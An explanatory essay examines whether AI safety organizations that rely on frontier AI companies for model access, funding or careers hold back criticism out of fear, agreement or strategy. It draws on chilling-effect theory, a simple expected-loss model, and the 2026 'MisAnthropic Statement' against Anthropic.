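# Self-censorship among AI safety organizations that depend on AI companies

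## How organizations come to silence themselves without being asked

Many organizations outside the AI companies work to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence by doing research, testing models, giving grants or campaigning. These safety organizations often depend on the frontier AI developers they judge, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, for early access to models and in some cases for money, jobs or a chance to be heard. Critics think this dependence leads the organizations to withhold criticism they believe is true because they fear what the companies would do, although no company has asked them to keep quiet. Other observers attribute the silence to agreement with the companies or to tactics, and some suspect that years of dependence have changed what people in the organizations believe. Choosing between these explanations requires a clear idea of what self-censorship is and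 how it could arise when nobody demands it.

### An invented case

Suppose an AI company writes a risk report, which describes the dangers of a new model and why the company thinks they are under control. It gives the report to an evaluator, a safety organization that tests AI companies' models or reviews their risk reports. The evaluator's reviewer notices that when the company tested whether the model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, it didn't give the model web search, which every customer will have. The reported score is therefore probably too low.

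The contract lets the evaluator publish whatever it likes, and nobody at the company has hinted at any consequence. But the company chooses its outside testers separately for each model without explaining its choices, and the next model is due in four months. The evaluator's director reads the draft review, wonders whether the paragraph on web search will keep the company from choosing them to test that model, and removes the paragraph.

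Self-censorship is withholding a view one would otherwise state because of the expected reaction to it. The psychologist Daniel Bar-Tal, quoted by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney in *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022), defines it more broadly as intentionally and voluntarily withholding information when no formal obstacle prevents sharing it. That definition would include someone who keeps quiet out of tact or laziness. The dispute about safety organizations is mostly about motive, so the definition used here has to include it.

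The case would not be self-censorship if certain details were different. If the contract had forbidden publication without the company's consent, a contractual gag would have kept the paragraph out, and anyone who obtained the contract could point to the clause. (Agreeing to such a clause might still have been timid.) If a manager at the company had called and asked for the paragraph to be removed, the director would have been obeying a demand. If the director had thought that a private memo would get the test rerun before release, whereas a public report would only make the company call its lawyers, the omission would have been strategic silence. That means withholding criticism because one judges, on a fair estimate of the consequences, that silence or private persuasion does more good. And if the reviewer had examined the test and found it sound, there would have been no criticism to cut.

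Whether a director leaves web search out of a review from fear, strategy or agreement, readers see the same published review. The three motives differ only in the director's reasoning, whereas a gag clause or a phone call leaves at least some trace.

Cutting a paragraph is one way of pleasing a company in advance. The evaluator might also steer its research away from questions that would embarrass the company, or praise a safety measure more than it deserves. These are all forms of anticipatory compliance, which means doing what one thinks a powerful party wants before it asks. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called the mechanism behind it the rule of anticipated reactions, and gave it a chapter of *Man and His Government* (1963). People who are subject to someone's influence adjust their conduct to the reaction they expect from that person, so influence can work without any command.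 An investigator who found no order in the company's files would therefore be wrong to conclude that the company had no influence on the review. The company may not even know that it had any, since in the invented case nobody there learns that the paragraph existed. Friedrich's rule leaves open the important question of whether people predict these reactions correctly.

### Fear of a penalty, or following the norm

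Lawyers call this behaviour the chilling effect, in which people refrain from permitted speech because they fear a penalty they might not suffer. In American law the idea concerns the state. *The Chilling Effect and the Problem of Private Action* (Youn, 2013) describes it as governmental action that indirectly deters a speaker from exercising First Amendment rights. An AI company that stops inviting a critic to test its models violates nobody's First Amendment rights, so applying the term to companies extends it beyond its legal meaning. The legal remedies do not apply to these cases, but the two main explanations of why people fall silent might.

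The older explanation is Frederick Schauer's. His *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978) starts from a person who wants to say something they know is lawful. Courts make mistakes, so a court might punish this person anyway, and defending a case costs money even for those who win. If these risks outweigh the wish to speak, a rational speaker says nothing, and the public loses speech that the law never meant to stop. Schauer regarded this theory as "just a branch of decision theory". He distinguished the effect from benign deterrence, which stops people who were about to break the law. Justice William Brennan had described the same pattern in the Supreme Court's 1964 decision in *New York Times v. Sullivan*. Brennan wrote that if critics of officials must be ready to prove every fact in court, they will "steer far wider of the unlawful zone", even when what they wanted to say is true.

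The evaluator fits the role of the speaker in this theory. The paragraph on web search is permitted and, as far as the reviewer can tell, correct, but the company's staff might think it unfair, and arguing with them could take weeks. The evaluator could also lose access to unreleased models, internal information and meetings with decision-makers, all of which the company can grant or refuse at will. Schauer's list of punishments includes fines and prison, but the closest to this is the loss of a government benefit. On this theory, uncertainty is the main cause of self-censorship, because an evaluator that knew exactly which criticisms would lose it access to the next model could safely publish all the others.

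Penney thinks Schauer's theory gets human behaviour wrong because people often act without weighing costs and benefits, and often do not know what the law says. Penney cites a review of research on criminal deterrence that put its effects at "modest to negligible". Penney also thinks the theory fails to explain chills where no legal penalty exists. The main evidence is Penney's own study of Wikipedia, which followed 48 articles on subjects connected with terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "Al Qaeda", over 32 months. In June 2013, midway through that period, newspapers published Edward Snowden's revelations about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Average monthly views of the articles then fell by 19.5%, and their rising trend turned downward. Comparison groups of articles on less sensitive subjects showed no similar drop. Reading Wikipedia is legal, and the press had reported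 no arrests for it.

Penney's explanation is conformity. People who are unsure what to say or do, because the law is vague or someone may be watching, follow what others do or what they believe others would do. The classic evidence is a 1930s experiment in which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif sat people alone in a dark room and asked them how far a point of light had moved. The light was stationary, but in the dark it seems to drift, and the estimates varied widely. Sherif then had people watch in groups of three and call out their answers, and the answers within each group converged. When the same people went back to watching alone, they kept to their group's figure.

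On this view, a chill produces speech of the accepted kind as well as removing other speech. An evaluator that doesn't know how much criticism a company will tolerate reads what other evaluators have published, finds it mild, and writes something mild too, without anyone having estimated a penalty. The next evaluator then takes each cautious review as evidence of the norm. Penney's later book, *Chilling Effects* (2025), adds that this can happen without people noticing. Its introduction, *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, gives four factors that strengthen a chill: observation, uncertainty, a personal threat, and the power and authority behind it. The hypothetical evaluator faces some of each. The company reads everything the evaluator publishes about it, doesn't disclose its reasons for choosing testers, deals with so few testers that it can tell them apart, and controls the one thing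 the evaluator needs.

According to the introduction, conformity can also have the opposite effect, because people under threat will speak more harshly if harsh speech is the norm in their group. A safety organization whose friends and donors despise the AI companies might well hold back praise for those companies.

Penney's evidence overturns less of Schauer's theory than Penney suggests, at least for organizations. The Wikipedia readers faced no legal penalty, but Penney grants that they may have feared ending up on a watch list, in which case they were still responding to possible consequences. Experiments that test whether a picture of a pair of eyes makes people follow norms more closely are a cleaner test, because the participants know that nobody is watching, but the results conflict. Two meta-analyses found that such pictures do not make people more generous, while other work found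 an effect on antisocial behaviour. The research on criminal deterrence deals largely with individuals, many of whom do not know the rules. An evaluator has a board, a budget and perhaps a lawyer, and it may discuss a sensitive paragraph for a week, so it is much closer than those individuals to the calculating speaker in Schauer's theory.

The theories also imply different remedies. If organizations keep quiet because they calculate that criticism could reduce their access, a believable written promise that it won't should make them more willing to speak. If they keep quiet to conform, the promise might change little until a respected organization publishes blunt criticism and the others see that it can be done.

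### Why vagueness works

Perry Link, a scholar of Chinese language and literature, described censorship in China in *The Anaconda in the Chandelier*, an essay published in The New York Review of Books in April 2002. The Soviet Union, Link writes, printed handbooks of forbidden phrases and employed a large bureaucracy to enforce the bans. The Chinese Communist Party never did this. It kept the rules vague on purpose and relied on writers and editors to judge for themselves how far they could go. Link compares the Party to a giant snake coiled in a chandelier above a room. The snake hardly ever moves, but the people underneath adjust their behavior in response to its silent message, "You yourself decide".

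Link explains what the vagueness achieves. When the authorities arrest a scholar and give no clear reason, the reason could be almost anything, so every scholar who hears of it has cause to worry. A precise charge would reassure most of them. Someone who does not know where the line runs also has to be careful about everything, not just about one topic. In the summer of 2001, after China had arrested two scholars with American ties, a young professor at an American university cancelled a research trip there. Her subject was the Tang dynasty, which ended in 907. She didn't think her topic would cause trouble, but she had no idea what would. Vague rules also let officials punish whom they like for reasons of their own and cite the rule afterwards. (The remaining advantage on Link's list, that a prisoner who doesn't know the charge may confess to something new, has no counterpart among AI companies.)

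One of Link's examples is very similar to that of the invented evaluator. In 1999 an American news organization asked a leading American scholar for a television interview about Falun Gong, a religious movement the Chinese government was suppressing. The scholar refused, though no official had threatened him. He wanted to keep doing fieldwork in China, and he knew that foreigners who displeased the authorities could lose visas, interviews and access to archives.

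The comparison has limits. The Chinese government backed its vagueness with prison and sometimes execution, whereas an AI company can do little worse to an evaluator than stop working with it. Link's evidence is mostly stories from his own circle, and he says that self-censorship is hard to measure, partly because no scholar likes to admit to it. An AI company may also be vague simply because it has never written down how it picks its testers, rather than by design. That makes little difference to the evaluator, since the mechanism requires only a party that can withdraw something valuable at will and has not said when it would. Penney cites the historian Quentin Skinner on seventeenth-century writers who held that merely knowing one lives under an arbitrary power limits one's liberty, even if that power is not cruel and never acts.

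China had barred Link from the mainland in 1996, according to The Wire China, so by 2002 he had already lost the access his colleagues were afraid of losing. Yet he left their names out of the essay to spare them trouble, and remarked that the anaconda had reached him through his friends. A safety organization with no access of its own might likewise hold back to protect a partner or grantee that has some. Link also observes that people who live with such taboos long enough come to find them natural, at which point it is doubtful whether they are still withholding anything.

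### The choice as a sum

A sceptic may grant all of this and remain unmoved. If nobody has threatened the evaluator, then surely its silence is its own doing. The US Supreme Court reasoned in roughly this way in 2013, in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*, when it turned away people who said that government surveillance had chilled them. The Court called their injuries "self-inflicted" and their fears too speculative. How far the same reproach fits a safety organization depends on whether it had good grounds for expecting a loss, and a simple inequality helps here. An organization that cares only about doing good should speak if

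V > p × L

where V is the good the statement would do, p is the perceived chance that making it will cost the organization its relationship with the company, and L is the value of what it would then lose. The right-hand side is the expected loss. Penney is probably right that many people never do this sum. It is still a useful standard to hold their decisions against.

This example uses invented numbers, measured in months of one employee's ordinary safety work. Publishing the paragraph on web search would do as much good as 10 months of that work, because other companies would correct their tests too. Losing access to the next model would do as much harm as losing 100 months. If the director puts the chance of losing access at 5%, the expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5 months, which is less than 10, so the evaluator should publish. At 40%, the expected loss is 40 months, and the evaluator should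 keep quiet. The decision changes at V/L, here 10%, so the same organization, with the same values, could publish or withhold the same paragraph depending only on its guess about the company.

If the guess of 40% is accurate, publishing would gain 10 and lose 40 on average, so silence is better by the equivalent of 30 months' work. A private memo might be better still. The company would fix its own test, but nobody else would learn of the fault. If that did 4 months' worth of good and the memo carried a 1% risk, its net value would be 4 − 1 = 3, compared with zero for saying nothing. An evaluator that reasons this way is self-censoring, because it withholds its view due to the expected reaction. Its silence is also strategic, because it rests on a fair estimate of the consequences, even if others would value those consequences differently.

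If the true chance is 5% but the director believes it is 40%, the silence is a mistake. Publishing would have brought a net gain of 5, which the evaluator gave up out of needless fear. It can't detect the mistake, because its calculation is the same whether or not the 40% is right. An outsider can't fairly call the evaluator cowardly either without knowing what the company would have done. The natural way to estimate p for critics of AI companies is to look at how those who have spoken out have been treated.

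An evaluator that overestimates the risk of losing access if it criticises a company will also find it hard to correct the mistake. If it keeps quiet and gets the next model, it can easily credit its silence, and it never sees how the company would have taken the criticism. Other evaluators that are just as fearful have no experience to share and may supply only rumours. An evaluator that underestimates the risk, by contrast, finds out when it publishes and loses access to the next model. One would therefore expect excessive fear to last longer than excessive boldness, even among people who reason well.

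The director can also misjudge V and L. L should count only the damage to safety work, but the director may be tempted to add the staff's salaries and the pleasure of being consulted. V is easy to set too low because the benefits of a published criticism are spread over people the evaluator will never meet.

The same calculation can discourage organizations from signing joint letters. Suppose that forty organizations much like the evaluator are considering a public letter asking the company to give outside testers more time before each release. If all forty sign, the letter will do 80 months' worth of good. Most of that comes from the first dozen names, and the fortieth adds perhaps a tenth of a month, because a reader unmoved by thirty-nine names will not be persuaded by one more. But if the company stops working with the signatories, the fortieth loses access to the next model just as surely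 as the first, so L is still 100. With V at 0.1, the evaluator should sign only if p is below 0.1%. An organization that would publish its own criticism at a 5% risk will therefore refuse to sign a joint letter at a 1% risk.

The forty organizations would gain as a group by signing even when p is 1%, since the letter is worth 80 and their expected losses total 40. But each one, deciding alone and expecting the rest to sign, does better by not signing. In practice, p is likely to fall as the list grows, because a company that drops forty testers may have none left, and an organizer can help by withholding the names until enough organizations have signed. A well-known organization's signature also adds more than a tenth of a month. Still, an ordinary organization's signature adds less with each name already on the list, while its potential loss stays the same. A missing signature is therefore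 very weak evidence that an organization disagrees with the letter.

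## The view that safety organizations stay quiet out of fear

People who think safety organizations stay quiet out of fear can point to *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public attack on Anthropic that about ninety people signed on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. Dan Hendrycks, whose organization was behind the statement, said that numerous safety groups agreed with it in private but felt unable to sign without risking their relationships or funding. On the fear view, this is typical, and groups that are critical of AI companies usually pass up chances to say so because they fear the consequences.

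### A statement on the eve of a share offering

In the three-sentence statement, the signatories say that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI systems that do the work of building better AI systems. They point out that Anthropic itself warns that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. They accuse the company of using its image as a safe developer to court investors, employees and the public, even though it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and call on people to reject what they see as a reckless attempt to gain power in the name of the greater good. They say in a short introduction that they single out Anthropic because, although its rivals are in the same race, only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company and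 uses that reputation for commercial and political ends.

Constantin (2026), in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, names the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, as the statement's organizer. In its press release that day, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), CAIS said it had joined a coalition of prominent figures. But six days later, in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote that CAIS had led the statement. The statement's website also lists CAIS's contact addresses.

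According to Constantin, CAIS made three charges against Anthropic in support. The first is that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while pitching it to investors as a core advantage. The second is that in February 2026 Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company will slow development or strengthen safeguards, by dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally. The third is that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

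The first signatories had little in common. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and three winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed alongside Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which wants to halt AI development. About 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026), and Hiscott and Hendrycks counted more than 1,000 by 24 November.

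Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a reply. Two months earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. A spokesperson responded that Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and biology, and to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which CAIS would later accuse it of weakening.

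Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the signatories, made a longer case the day after the statement appeared. Writing as So8res (2026), he argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that Anthropic fails by the standards of its own leaders. Leaders of AI companies admit a sizable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity. They justify building them anyway by saying that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Soares isn't sure whether that could be moral. But he thinks that anyone who takes on the job has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it, and that Anthropic is not doing so. He also calls the company's communications "slimy", a word that an evaluator hoping to test Anthropic's next model would probably avoid.

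### The groups that did not sign

There are good reasons for caution about Hendrycks's claim. He organized the statement, so he had an interest in explaining why other organizations were missing from it. He named none of them, so nobody can ask them, and he described no threat from Anthropic or anyone else. The groups may also have given lack of money as a polite excuse. Someone who finds a statement crude or unfair may not want to say so to an organizer they will meet again.

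The groups' anonymity doesn't count against the claim, because naming them would have exposed them to the reaction they feared. But saying how many groups there were, and whether they feared losing a grant or access to models, would not identify any of them.

What the groups meant by "relationships" also matters. An organization may value its relationship with Anthropic because staff enjoy being consulted, or because it has persuaded the company to fix things before and hopes to do so again. In the second case, its silence might be strategic. Similarly, a director may want a grant to keep staff employed or to keep useful research going. Hendrycks's claim, if true, shows that the groups censored themselves, but not that they were wrong to do so.

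The list of early signatories fits the fear view fairly well. About half were academics, many in fields such as pure mathematics and moral philosophy, who probably need nothing from Anthropic. The leaders of about ten safety organizations also signed, including the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and the Midas Project, so the field was far from silent. But most of these groups campaign, or do research that doesn't require a company's unreleased models. No early signatory listed an affiliation with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI companies' models, or Epoch AI, which tracks what AI systems can do.

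The pattern also matches a prediction made before the statement existed. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* considered which nonprofits would benefit once Anthropic's staff could sell their shares. It thought it reasonable to suspect that PauseAI, MIRI and Evitable, a group founded by the researcher David Krueger, would get little of the money. Leaders of all three signed in November. On the fear view, they could speak because they had nothing to lose. (The groups that think worst of Anthropic would in any case be the first to sign and the last to attract its employees' donations.)

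CAIS itself fits less well, because it led the attack although it had not visibly ruled out donations from employees of AI companies. According to Transformer, it had published no policy on them.

### Earlier testimony

Hendrycks was repeating an argument that people in the field had made for years, mostly on discussion forums. In 2024 one forum writer described criticism of AI companies as a public good that nobody had enough reason to supply. If a critic shows that a company has broken a commitment, journalists, regulators and the public all benefit, but only the critic suffers for it. The writer thought critics stood to lose jobs, money and reputation.

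Many people who enter AI safety hope to work at an AI company, for the salary, the prestige and the chance to influence the technology from inside. They believe that a reputation for criticizing the companies would rule this out, and the writer agreed. As a result, strong criticism comes only from people who have already given up on such a job. This could reinforce itself, because if everyone who hopes to become an insider keeps quiet, a company can more easily dismiss its remaining critics as outsiders who don't understand the work.

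The writer added that the field's money came largely from the companies and from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The writer thought Open Philanthropy favoured approaches that suited the companies. When funding became scarcer, the writer noticed a change in how people talked about the companies and Open Philanthropy.

Concern for reputation discouraged criticism less directly. Groups that criticized the companies, or took their concerns to politicians and the public, acquired labels such as "unilateralist" and "not serious". The writer accepted that people had real doubts about some of these groups but suspected that people emphasized those doubts more when a group was openly critical. Employers and funders also valued good judgment, a quality so subjective that people became afraid to contradict the views the companies and Open Philanthropy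 favoured. Such a vague standard could work much like the unstated rules Perry Link described in China.

A second participant, who had published a scorecard of the companies' safety practices, partly agreed. This participant wrote that people often didn't criticize the companies publicly because they worried about the effects on themselves, their organization or people associated with them. But senior people in AI safety had overwhelmingly approved of the scorecard, and the participant was fairly sure that Open Philanthropy liked good criticism of the companies. The first writer replied that the scorecard hardly threatened the companies' interests. In this writer's experience, people welcomed detailed grading but were much less receptive to attacks on the whole approach, such as criticism of the idea that companies should write their own safety policies. The writer conceded that criticism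 had become less taboo over the previous year.

A commenter in a separate discussion believed that Open Philanthropy avoided people who might embarrass it or its main donor, or strain its relations with possible allies. In the commenter's view, it would never ask grantees to respect these limits, because the request would cause a scandal if it came out, but grantees who failed to infer them would get less money each time, or none. Grantees might then silence themselves without being told to, a form of anticipatory compliance. This might happen even if no one at the grantmaker intended it, since applicants can see who gets grants and draw their own conclusions.

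This account is hard to test because almost any evidence fits it. An unstated rule leaves no more trace than the absence of a rule, and a grantee who loses funding for mediocre work may prefer to blame their candour. The commenter knew this, and warned that such speculation is very hard and makes people somewhat paranoid. The commenter also thought that the worst effects of the grantmaker's caution lay outside criticism of AI companies, and included a reluctance to fund anything right of centre in policy. In the commenter's view, criticizing OpenAI had become quite safe, because its relations with the grantmaker had broken down after OpenAI's board briefly removed its chief executive in 2023. Criticizing Anthropic was slightly risky. The commenter thought a mixture of praise and criticism would do no harm, but that it was unwise to tell the company that it was bad for the world or ought to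 stop.

The first forum writer and the commenter on grantmaking both thought that organizations could safely publish specific criticisms but not an overall verdict. If they are right, self-censorship would be hard to see, because a timid organization could still publish long lists of faults. It might report that a test was too weak and a deadline too short, but never say that the company should not be building the system at all. The MisAnthropic Statement is almost entirely a verdict, so these writers would expect dependent organizations to avoid that kind of document.

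Others in these discussions pointed to social pressure. One said that people close to Open Philanthropy had a habit of checking with others before saying or doing anything, and were much readier to criticize action than inaction. A person with a sharp criticism would then hear several reasons to soften it or wait, each perhaps sensible, before anyone outside had read it. Another thought that friendship between the leaders of Open Philanthropy and Anthropic was a bigger conflict of interest than money. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its founders.

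Nearly all the evidence for this view is testimony about other people. The writers describe what their colleagues fear, but don't identify a particular finding that somebody deleted. One critic said Anthropic does more than any other company to make people who worry about human extinction silence themselves, but gave no example. In 2025 a student wrote that many AI safety advocates quietly hoped to work at Anthropic or another AI company and would not denounce a future employer, but gave no example either. The student also wondered whether Open Philanthropy's money steered the field away from campaigning against the companies, but had little confidence in that suspicion. Such suspicions can spread through a field even if nobody has seen the thing happen. Still, people who censor themselves have good reason not to say so. The scorecard's author accepted that fear of the consequences was common,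 which is stronger evidence than the same statement from an aggrieved critic because the author thought the field received criticism well.

Elmore went further than the forum writers and accused a grantmaker by name. Transformer reports that she has publicly said Coefficient Giving does not fund PauseAI US "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient Giving does not seem to have answered this directly. Its statement to Transformer for the same article concerns its growing work with other donors. In October 2025 it had admitted that it held a concentrated share of the philanthropic funding for AI safety, and asked other funders to "correct our blind spots and make new bets", but it did not admit to serving Anthropic. A grantmaker can also decline to fund a protest group because it doubts that protest works.

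The article is also weak evidence against the broadest form of the fear view. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, yet it published Elmore's accusation.

### What a critic could lose

Evaluators' most immediate worry is access to unreleased models, and the work of testing those models may soon become more valuable. In the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy announced on 24 February 2026, Anthropic recommends that the major AI companies commission independent bodies, such as auditors, to review their safety claims. If companies do so, there will be more work for reviewers, but each company will choose its own reviewers unless someone else appoints them.

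Career concerns affect individuals more than organizations, but an organization can publish only what its staff are willing to write. A director may be ready to lose Anthropic's goodwill while the researcher who found the problem hopes to apply there next year. Safety researchers and Anthropic employees mix a good deal. In February 2026, nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for a San Francisco conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good and that has supplied much of AI safety's funding. According to Transformer, that was more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence division combined.

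The potential donations have grown very quickly. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In March, Transformer put the pledges at about $5.4 billion per founder, or $37.8 billion in all. It used a Forbes estimate that each founder held about 1.8% of the company, which investors then valued at $380 billion. The total was nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had ever given away.

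Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic went public in November at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. If each founder still held 1.8%, a stake would be worth $27 billion, and 80% of that is $21.6 billion. For seven founders the total is about $151 billion, four times the figure in March. The true amount is probably somewhat lower, because issuing new shares reduces existing owners' percentages, and Anthropic sold more than $81 billion worth in the offering alone. The share price will also change, and the pledges are not legally binding.

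Most of this money may go to causes other than AI safety, since donors with ties to effective altruism also support malaria nets, vitamin supplements and political candidates. But if safety organizations received only 1% of $151 billion, that would be $1.5 billion, more than a third of what Coefficient Giving had spent on all its causes by March. Other Anthropic employees also have shares they could donate. In early 2026, before the listing, the company let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion worth of shares.

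The timing of the statement therefore made signing it riskier. CAIS published it the day before many potential donors became much richer on paper, and the text could only harm the company their wealth came from. The invitation to sign was especially awkward for a nonprofit that planned to ask Anthropic employees for donations in 2027, even if it had never taken money from Anthropic and didn't need access to its models.

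### Money from a company, its staff and its shareholders

Safety organizations could have different fears depending on whether their money comes from an AI company, its employees, or a foundation that owns its shares. Critics often treat these sources as the same.

A company that funds an organization directly can stop paying when it dislikes what the organization publishes. This takes only one decision by people whose job is to protect the company. Anthropic, for example, donated $20 million directly to Public First Action, an advocacy group that supports political candidates who favour AI safety regulation.

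Employees who donate their own wealth don't act for the company, and their employer can't order them to withdraw a gift. They also disagree with one another, and some might admire a group that criticizes their employer well. But they all have a large holding in one company, and most presumably believe that working there does good. A commenter on a forum for effective altruists, quoted by Transformer, predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". An organization might therefore fear that a blunt verdict on Anthropic would put off fifty possible donors at once, even if no one coordinated them. It would have no way to find out beforehand, since people rarely explain why they didn't donate.

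Anthropic wants its outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But Karnofsky, who led the work on its new Responsible Scaling Policy, has acknowledged that many employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofits that might do the reviewing. The requirement could make some organizations bolder. If a gift from an Anthropic employee counted as a financial interest, an evaluator that wanted to review Anthropic's claims would have a reason to refuse it, and would then not have to fear losing it.

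Funding from a foundation that owns shares in an AI company is a less direct form of dependence. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose foundation Good Ventures is Coefficient Giving's largest funder, invested in Anthropic. In a hostile post on X, Bass (2026) claims that Good Ventures' holding grew from $500 million early in 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about sixteen months later, and that METR and much of the field depend on it. Bass concludes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". The figures are unconfirmed, and even if they are correct, a shareholder's grants are not payments from the company. Bass also accuses these organizations of exaggerating the danger of AI because alarm helps Anthropic, not of saying too little about it.

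Even on Bass's figures, a grantee would have little reason to protect Anthropic's share price. Suppose a critical report permanently lowers Anthropic's value by 1%, and the foundation spends 5% of its holding each year. The holding falls by $77 million and yearly grants fall by $3.85 million, so an organization that receives 1% of those grants loses $38,500 a year. If the foundation instead ends the grant because it dislikes the report, the organization loses its entire $3.85 million a year, a hundred times as much. A grantee who is afraid should therefore worry about the funder's reaction to the report, and hardly at all about the stock market's. This holds whether or not the funder owns shares, so Elmore's charge of serving Anthropic's interests matters more here than Bass's.

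Safety organizations have very different rules about taking money from AI companies and their employees. Transformer reports that METR takes nothing from AI companies, from their executives, or from "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". METR said it had been much stricter in practice and had turned down donations to protect its "actual and perceived impartiality". Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. CAIS, MIRI and the research group FAR.AI had published no policy on donations from those companies' employees. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses money from frontier AI companies and does not currently take personal donations from their employees.

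METR's leaders presumably adopted the rule because they think donations could influence an evaluator, or at least appear to. But the rule covers only money, and METR could refuse every dollar from Anthropic's founders and still need Anthropic to let it examine the next model. So rules about donations don't reliably predict who will speak bluntly. In November the heads of CAIS and MIRI, neither of which had published a policy on employees' donations, signed the statement on its first day, while nobody on the early list gave METR as an affiliation. An evaluator may stay off such lists simply to look impartial, as an auditor would.

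## The view that silence is mostly agreement or strategy

An evaluator that stays off public lists to look impartial has a reason for its silence other than fear. Other organizations may think Anthropic is the best of the AI companies, or that a particular criticism of it is wrong. Some may share a complaint but dislike its wording, and some may expect to achieve more by talking to the company's staff in private. People who favour these explanations can accept that fear exists, but they deny that it accounts for most of the silence. They suspect that critics who feel sure of their own case too readily mistake disagreement for cowardice.

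### Thinking well of the company

People who worry about AI can judge Anthropic's record differently. In October 2026 the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed nine things about the company that troubled him. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that the list included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had helped pass SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular. He added that it had built strict filters against biological weapons, delayed the release of a model called Mythos, and refused to sell to companies based in China. Amodei argued that these steps were commercially costly and far outweighed Calvin's list.

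Mowshowitz accepts that the downsides were real, though he thinks other considerations left Anthropic no choice in several cases. He writes that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". Which half of that judgment a reader stresses depends on how hard they think it is to make AI safe. Anthropic looks well placed if the job mainly takes competent people who care about the danger, but if it takes much more than that, the outlook is grim whichever company leads. An evaluator that held the first view would publish little criticism of Anthropic even if it had nothing to lose.

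Some of Anthropic's harshest critics accept much of the case for it. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) calls the company's strategy deeply flawed. CA23 interprets the strategy as racing to build the most capable AI Anthropic thinks it can control, then pausing and using its lead over competitors to do safety research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. But CA23 also concedes that Anthropic's models behave better than OpenAI's in ordinary use, that commercial success helps a company influence policy, and that Anthropic has probably made its competitors more careful. Someone who gave these points slightly more weight could sincerely side with the company.

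That person would also have a strategic reason, unrelated to access, to keep quiet about Anthropic's faults. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a responsible company at the frontier raises standards for the whole industry. If that is right, criticism that drives away Anthropic's customers or staff may send them to a less careful company. An organization could believe the criticism and still judge that publishing it would make the world more dangerous.

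One writer decided in 2025 that they had been too critical of Anthropic. They had complained that Amodei put the chance of AI causing something close to human extinction at about 25% and was trying to build superintelligence anyway. They still found the two hard to reconcile, but had come to value Amodei's openness about his belief. They thought it was best to hold true beliefs and act accordingly, second best to hold true beliefs and not act accordingly, and worst to hold false beliefs. People who believe in the danger but don't act accordingly can become consistent by changing what they do or by ceasing to believe in it, and the second is usually easier, so harsh criticism might push them to stop believing. The writer also thought that Anthropic had a better safety culture than its rivals and made expensive gestures to show that it cared.

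The argument has some force against *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories single out Anthropic for its safety image and so spare rivals that never claimed to be safe. But it applies only to complaints of inconsistency. It gives no reason to withhold the finding that a company ran a biological test without web search, since the company can respond only by rerunning the test or defending the original test.

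The person who wrote the 2024 scorecard of AI companies had a different objection to treating criticism as a public good. Criticism isn't obviously good by default, the writer argued, and the work is better thought of as evaluation, which has to track the truth and often helps by noticing what companies do well. A critic who finds fault with every company doesn't help readers judge which one is worse. The writer also defended some of the labels attached to outspoken groups. In the writer's view, Conjecture, an AI company with links to campaigns for strict limits on the technology, had done frustrating things, and most criticism of that advocacy was legitimate and did not come only from people who opposed criticizing the companies.

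The forum writer on the other side agreed that the ideal is simply to seek the truth, but replied that an evaluator's surroundings can bias the search. If friends, employers and funders all welcome praise of a company more warmly than blame, an evaluator that tries to be neutral will tend to drift towards praise. The scorecard's author, the best witness for the agreement view, does not think that agreement explains everything. The author admitted that senior people's warm reception of the scorecard might be a selection effect, because those who disliked it may have kept quiet, and had also granted that people often hold back out of worry.

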